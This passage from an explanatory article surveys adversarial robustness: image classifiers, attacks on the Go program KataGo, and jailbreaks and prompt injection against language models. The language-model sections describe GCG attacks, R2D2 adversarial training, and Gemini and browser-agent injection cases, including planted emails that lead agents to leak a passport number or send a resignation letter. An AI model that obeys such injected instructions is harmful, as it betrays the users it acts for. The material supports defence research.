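The ImageNet comparison is also demanding because the ordinary network, CoCa, learned from a huge collection of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust networks in Bunzel's survey used no extra training data. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, the robust ones averaged 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Those gaps may be too low because the ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes that have since improved, and some of the largest CIFAR-10 networks had to be matched with smaller ones.

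### More images

In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10, using extra unlabelled photographs. Their network reaches 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 59.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for the original TRADES network, which used no extra images.

RobustBench also lists two versions of a larger network, a WRN-70-16, from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). This is a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width. Training on extra photographs raised both its clean accuracy, from 85.3% to 91.1%, and its robust accuracy, from 57.1% to 65.9%, which suggests that the trade-off between them is not fixed.

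Researchers then replaced the extra photographs with generated images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can create a new one by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 on 50 million such images plus the original training images, and reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. An earlier project had used 100 million generated images with a network of the same size, but reached only 88.7% and 66.1%. Better images probably account for part of the difference, though the training methods also differed.

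Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

The classifier did almost as well when trained only on generated pictures as it did with the best mixture of real and generated ones. The diffusion model that generated them had learned from the same 50,000 photographs available to the classifier, but it can produce plausible pictures between and around the real ones, and the classifier then has to resist attacks on those too. This fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

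Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that realism isn't the main reason generated images help, because these images tend to be easier to classify than real ones. They also measured how many directions of variation in its features a network needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Training with generated images reduced this number from 14 to 11, so the network relied on a slightly simpler set of features.

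### Larger networks and longer training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to many adversarial training runs. These formulas predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They found that earlier record-holders had used more computation than their robustness required. One of their networks, with 82 layers but only half the width of the WRN-70-16, reached 71.6% robust accuracy. Their largest, which has 94 layers and was trained on 300 million generated images, reached 73.7%, still the highest in the ranking.

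Wu and colleagues passed that figure with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. Earlier attempts to make transformers robust on CIFAR-10 had fallen behind wide residual networks. Wu's transformers needed many generated images and a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Switching from the usual optimiser to one called Lion raised their clean accuracy from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the same change made almost no difference to a wide residual network.

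The table shows what size and training time added, using 50 million generated images. ViT-L/2 is the larger transformer.

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.8 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.9 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

Wu and colleagues report a 3.9-point improvement over the previous best, but they compare their result with a network that scored 71.1%. Their result is 1.3 points higher than that of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues.

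### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and generated images that perfectly match the statistics of real ones. The prediction is extrapolated from networks that score far lower, and it assumes current training methods.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed their original class. If so, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the right answer, and 100% robust accuracy is not a realistic goal on this benchmark.

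Robust networks could match people's accuracy and still see images differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, argues that such networks need not sort images into categories as people do.

### Training on a billion web images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, a framework that makes adversarial training practical on web image collections far larger than ImageNet. Its largest network, a vision transformer called ViT-g, was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images. Its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack beat the previous records by 11.4 points for L-infinity attacks, 14.2 for L2 and 12.9 for L1.

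AdvXL raised the L-infinity record from about 59.6% to roughly 71%, well above the highest score in the RobustBench ranking, which doesn't include it. AdvXL increased data and network size together, so the result suggests that the networks in the ranking are held back by a lack of data, size or both.

### Learning from a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can also help without generating any images. Huang and colleagues found that its internal features were harder to disturb than those of an ordinary classifier, and more varied than those of an adversarially trained one. They therefore trained classifiers to produce similar features:

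$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; h_{\text{diff}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $h(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's features for the attacked image, and $h_{\text{diff}}(\tilde{x})$ is the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. A small trainable network, $g$, maps between the two kinds of features. The loss falls as the two sets of features become more alike, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this similarity gets. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model.

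On CIFAR-10 the method raised both accuracies, with or without generated images:

| Generated images | Network | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.6 → 89.2 | 55.3 → 57.7 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.1 → 92.3 | 63.4 → 64.1 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4 → 93.2 | 67.3 → 67.9 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.4 → 95.1 | 71.3 → 72.0 |

The method helps most when the network is trained without generated images, presumably because training on those images already teaches the network some of what the diffusion model has learned. On ImageNet, the method raised a mid-sized network's clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3% and its robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%.

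Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had been trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy in the test with one million generated images fell to 62.6%, lower than with no guidance, so training on noisy images doesn't explain the gain.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Raising the TRADES weight, $\beta$, is meant to trade clean accuracy for robustness. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues gained little robustness by raising it above 2. Going from 2 to 6 lowered their transformer's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%. The best robust accuracy was 71.3%, at $\beta = 3$. They didn't test values below 2, where robustness would presumably start to fall.

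Another approach mixes the predictions of an ordinary classifier with those of a robust one. If $s$ and $r$ are their lists of class probabilities, a simple mixture is

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\, r$$

Suppose the mixture gives the robust classifier a weight of $\alpha = 0.8$ and the ordinary classifier a weight of 0.2. In the worst case, an attacker makes the ordinary classifier give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture still gets the image right if the robust classifier's probability for the correct class is more than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 above its probability for any other class. On a clean image, a confident ordinary classifier can correct the robust one if the robust one rates a wrong class above the correct class by less than 0.25. Mixing therefore works best when the robust classifier has high confidence in its correct answers, even under attack, and low confidence in its mistakes.

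RobustBench lists two more elaborate mixtures, each combining an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WRN-70-16. Both score 95.2% on clean images, and they score 69.7% and 68.1% under attack. A single robust WRN-70-16 trained on as many generated images scores 93.3% on clean images and 70.7% under attack, so mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by one to three. The transformer with $\beta = 2$ has since matched the mixtures' clean accuracy with a single network and is more robust.

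In 2019, Cihang Xie and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve accuracy on clean images rather than robustness. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread. These statistics differ between clean and adversarial images, so their method, AdvProp, gives each kind its own normalisation layers while sharing the other parameters. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. AdvProp raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, so training on adversarial examples need not lower it, but the method doesn't provide the robustness discussed here.

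### Gentler attacks on borderline images

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that adversarial training wastes effort on images close to the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that an attack could push into the wrong class with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved its accuracy on clean images. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

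A possible reason is that the full attack pushes a borderline image far into another class. To classify it correctly, the network has to bend its decision boundary sharply, which may not help it classify new images.

Wang and colleagues use weaker attacks on borderline images and add a second term to the loss. They make two altered copies of each image, such as crops, and attack both. The added term trains the network to make its answer for a blend of the attacked copies match the same blend of its answers for the unattacked ones. This encourages predictions to change gradually. They report a better trade-off than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on three datasets. They used small and medium-sized networks, so it is not yet known whether the method would help very large networks trained on millions of generated images.

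Sparse fine-tuning updates only the roughly 5% of parameters with the largest gradients. It mainly saves memory, because training still has to compute every gradient and so takes about as much computation as full training. Wang, Ding and Wang compared it with LoRA, a popular method that freezes a network and trains small added matrices. On one transformer, ViT-B, sparse fine-tuning was 3.0 points more accurate than LoRA on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.8 points more accurate under PGD, with 3.1 million trainable parameters instead of 4.7 million. It also beat full training on ViT-B under all four attacks, but only came close on two other transformers. In these experiments, which ran on a single consumer graphics card, full adversarial training of ViT-B reached only 43.6% under PGD, so sparse fine-tuning's slightly higher accuracy is still far below the best results on CIFAR-10.

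### Do generated images give away the test?

Pan and Yao banned generated images from their benchmark of fast training methods. They argue that a set of several hundred million may blur the line between training and test data and make robust accuracy look too high. With enough generated images, some may closely resemble test images, and the network will have trained to resist attacks on near-copies of what it is tested on. Pan and Yao cite *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), in which Pan and other colleagues ask whether this similarity gives some networks an unfair advantage.

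Huang and colleagues point out that the leading method trains its diffusion model using no real images beyond the training set. If the generated images resemble test images, it is because the generator has learned from the training set what the classes look like, as it is meant to.

Two results suggest that near-copies of test images can't explain most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, one million generated images were enough for a WRN-28-10 to reach 63.4% robust accuracy, while a somewhat deeper network trained without them reached 55.3%. Using 20 million images and training for longer added only another four points. On ImageNet, where images are larger and more varied and close matches should be rarer, four million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another.

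The objection still matters when judging how far the CIFAR-10 results apply elsewhere, because a generator can cover ten classes of small pictures unusually well. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class, the best network on RobustBench also used 50 million generated images but reached only 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. A more direct test would be to attack the leading CIFAR-10 networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes.

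### What remains, and what it would cost

On CIFAR-10, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same period, but the gap has shrunk by a little less than half. The PGD-trained network of 2017 was 6.4 points behind the best ordinary network of 2018, which Bunzel puts at 93.6%. Today's best robust network is 3.7 points behind today's best ordinary one. Comparing the 2017 network with today's best ordinary network gives a larger starting gap of 12.4 points, but part of that comes from improvements in ordinary networks.

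Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 25 points below the best clean accuracy and 15 points below the predicted ceiling of 90%. On ImageNet, the robust network in the table is 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, and even AdvXL misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack.

Computation is now a serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a Google system with more than a hundred specialised chips. If each pass covers 50,000 images, training their best network took about 490,000 updates, or 43 hours at the speed they report. Pan and Yao's averaged PGD training reached 50.5% robust accuracy in about two hours with a much smaller network and no generated images.

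For the larger transformer, training five times as long raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points, or about 1.2 points for each doubling. Even if that rate continued, reaching 90% would take more than 12 further doublings, or over 5,000 times as much training. On the same machine, that would take more than 25 years.

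## Do language models and game-playing systems show the same weakness?

Language models and Go programs show a similar weakness. Training on known attacks teaches them to resist those attacks, but new attacks built against the trained system usually succeed, and these are often variations on old ones. It is less clear whether the cause is the same as in image classifiers.

### Why Go looked like an easy case

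In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo with a strategy known as the cyclic attack. KataGo misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups of its own stones, so the attacker steers the game towards such a ring and captures it.

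In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be easier to defend than image classification because the programs already play far better than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary skill, since the aim is to win against every opponent. They also knew which attack to stop, and it was simple enough that people can easily teach beginners to counter it.

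Tseng and colleagues tested each defence by training a new attacker through many games against a frozen copy of the defended program. The attacker could query the program's network on any position but could not see its parameters or gradients, a setup they call grey-box access.

### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer had already begun to use the first defence. From December 2022, some of the games KataGo played against itself in training started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The share of these games grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more such positions.

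For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker against the current defender and training the defender against that attacker. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the defender's training.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks analyse the board by combining local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why they make mistakes with large rings.

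The table shows how often attackers beat the defended programs. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays better than any human with about 64 or more.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
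| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Both forms of adversarial training worked against the attacks they had used. The version of KataGo trained on added positions never lost to the original attacker, and each defender in the nine rounds quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. But new attackers took little computation to train. The gift attacker needed 6% of the computation used to train its target, and the newly trained attacker in the nine-round experiment needed less than 5%.

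The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched for longer. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the research, reports that the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. When KataGo had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, a newly trained attacker won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attack on an undefended KataGo.

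The vision transformer has the weakness too, so convolution isn't needed for it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

### Why the patches didn't generalise

Most of the reliable attacks Tseng and colleagues found were cyclic. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and the attacks about equally hard to counter, but each variation was largely a new problem for the networks. They seem to have learned about particular rings instead of the general rule that a surrounded ring can be captured.

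A different kind of attack, the gift attack, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it then needs to take one back. The rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, so KataGo can't recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

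Tseng and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters strange strategies. They also point out that the nine rounds covered few attacks, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if researchers can find a faster way to produce them.

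### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can add 0.03 to a pixel, but can only change text by whole tokens. FGSM and PGD therefore don't apply directly, and the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

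Language models also have no natural counterpart to the perturbation budget, the small norm bound that separates permitted changes from the rest, because a real attacker may type anything. NIST describes a chatbot that censors a forbidden word in plain English but not when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. The two prompts mean the same thing, although they share few tokens.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Someone has to judge what counts as success. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models and found that the models' ranking depended on the measure of success.

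Making a language model more robust can also lead to over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. This is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, much like the small MNIST networks that gave every image the same label after PGD training.

Attacks on language models fall into two broad groups. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a harmful answer that the developer trained the model not to give. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim.

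### Training on adversarial prompts

The closest counterpart of multi-step adversarial training is a method called R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and tasks. It uses an attack called GCG, which searches for text that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely. If $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers the prompt $x$ with the reply $t$, GCG tries to minimise

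$$-\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

One such attack on a model with seven billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics chip. R2D2 uses eight prompts in each of 500 training steps, so attacking them all from scratch would take over 1,300 hours of chip time. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and, at each training step, ran only five more steps of GCG on the eight they chose. They replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep it varied. The training run took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 hours of chip time.

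After improving the prompts, the program updates the model to reduce the sum of three losses:

$$-\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right) \;-\; \log f_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal, $r$, more likely. The last term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, included to keep the model useful.

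GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models from Meta that had ordinary safety training. Every other attack in the comparison also succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against a similar model trained without R2D2. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes the prompts. Averaged over all the attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than the R2D2 model.

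The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, against 6.5 for a comparable model. The loss is modest, but MT-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Searching through tokens is slow, so other researchers went back to continuous perturbations. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues attacked these numbers directly, which restores something very close to the min-max objective used for images:

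$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, e(x) + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the prompt's embeddings and $y$ is the desired reply. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type the attack. Training on these attacks still made models more resistant to attacks written in real text, including GCG and PAIR, and took far less computation than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also warned that common tests of usefulness can miss over-refusal, because testers often run them without the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

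Also in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the model's internal activations instead. They chose perturbations that pushed the model towards a specific harmful behaviour, then trained it to behave well despite them. Their method made models more resistant to jailbreaks than R2D2 did, and again needed far less computation. It also helped remove backdoors when the defender didn't know the trigger.

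### Size alone doesn't help

Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness to attack within six families of language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although earlier work had suggested that larger models are harder to attack. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* likewise found that size didn't predict robustness among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

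Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that without adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. With it, larger models learned from fewer adversarial examples, but each example took so much more computation that a given improvement needed more in total. Attackers also gained steadily from using more computation, and in every model studied they gained faster than defenders did. Extrapolating from the trend for larger models, Howe and colleagues think it might still favour defenders in the long run.

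### What Google found with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models to resist injected instructions. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini makes a working call to the email or calendar tool containing the right number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation in advance, so the injected text has to work in many conversations.

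In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded on over 70% of test cases against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful prompt injection could cost less than $10 to develop.

Gemini 2.5's developers generated thousands of successful injections and placed them in varied conversations. For each one, they produced a reply that ignored the injection and carried out the user's request, and they trained the model on these replies. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. This training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks newly optimised against each model.

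| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success fell by an average of about 47 percentage points on each tool, so the training carried over to a tool it hadn't included. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and on the calendar tool TAP still worked almost every time. Beam Search, which nearly stopped working, produces strings of random tokens, while the other two attacks write ordinary language. Shi and colleagues suggest that the more capable Gemini 2.5 may follow ordinary-language instructions more readily, including injected ones. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

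The developers had also tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Gemini 2.5 reportedly showed no noticeable loss of general ability after adversarial training, and it matched other leading models on a public ranking based on users' preferences. The ranking shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but not how Gemini 2.5 would have scored without the training.

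In the hardest case, a simple instruction protected the model better than training did. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, after it had read the untrusted text, reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. The warning also leads to over-refusal, because users sometimes want the model to share private details with someone they trust.

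### Other developers and official guidance

In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. The company trained a language model to find successful prompt injections, then used them to train new versions of the agent. In one of these injections, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

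Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of the published defences they tested, including some that train the model on adversarial prompts.

In its 2025 guidance, NIST treats adversarial training as one of the leading defences for classifiers but gives it a smaller role for language models, where it is one of many measures that can make jailbreaks harder. NIST also advises designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious users can and will produce malicious output. Under that assumption, the data and tools the model can reach matter more. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the guidance, says that attacks are more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations.

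In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which is open for public comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and adds a separate index of these attacks.

### How close the parallel is

In all three fields, tests with familiar attacks made defences look much stronger than they were, but the tests failed in different ways. On ImageNet in 2017, attacks computed directly on the trained network were too weak, and attacks borrowed from other networks exposed the problem. The reverse happened with Gemini 2.5, where the borrowed attacks were too weak and it took attacks optimised directly on the model to reveal the weakness. The Gemini result looks more like a failure to generalise from the attacks used in training than like gradient masking.

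Gradient masking can't explain the Go results either, because the attackers never used KataGo's gradients. Those results are closer to the results for image networks that resisted small pixel changes but not rotations. R2D2 is harder to classify. It protects better against GCG, which uses gradients, than against attacks that don't. Either gradient masking or overfitting to GCG, the attack used in training, would produce that pattern.

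The best evidence of something like masking in language models comes from defences other than adversarial training, such as added warnings and filters, which Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, injections optimised on the undefended model worked better than those optimised on the defended one. Shi and colleagues compare this to obfuscated gradients, since the defended model may give the attacker's search a poor signal.

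The comparison between refusing harmless requests and losing accuracy on images is even looser. The theorems about images assume a fixed correct label and an attacker whose changes to the image are limited by a norm, so they don't show that a robust language model has to refuse harmless requests more often.

PGD training gives image classifiers lasting protection against perturbations up to a stated size, and a proof can sometimes confirm it. Language models and game-playing systems lack this advantage. A language model can be trained on embeddings perturbed within a set limit, but that limit doesn't restrict what an attacker can type.
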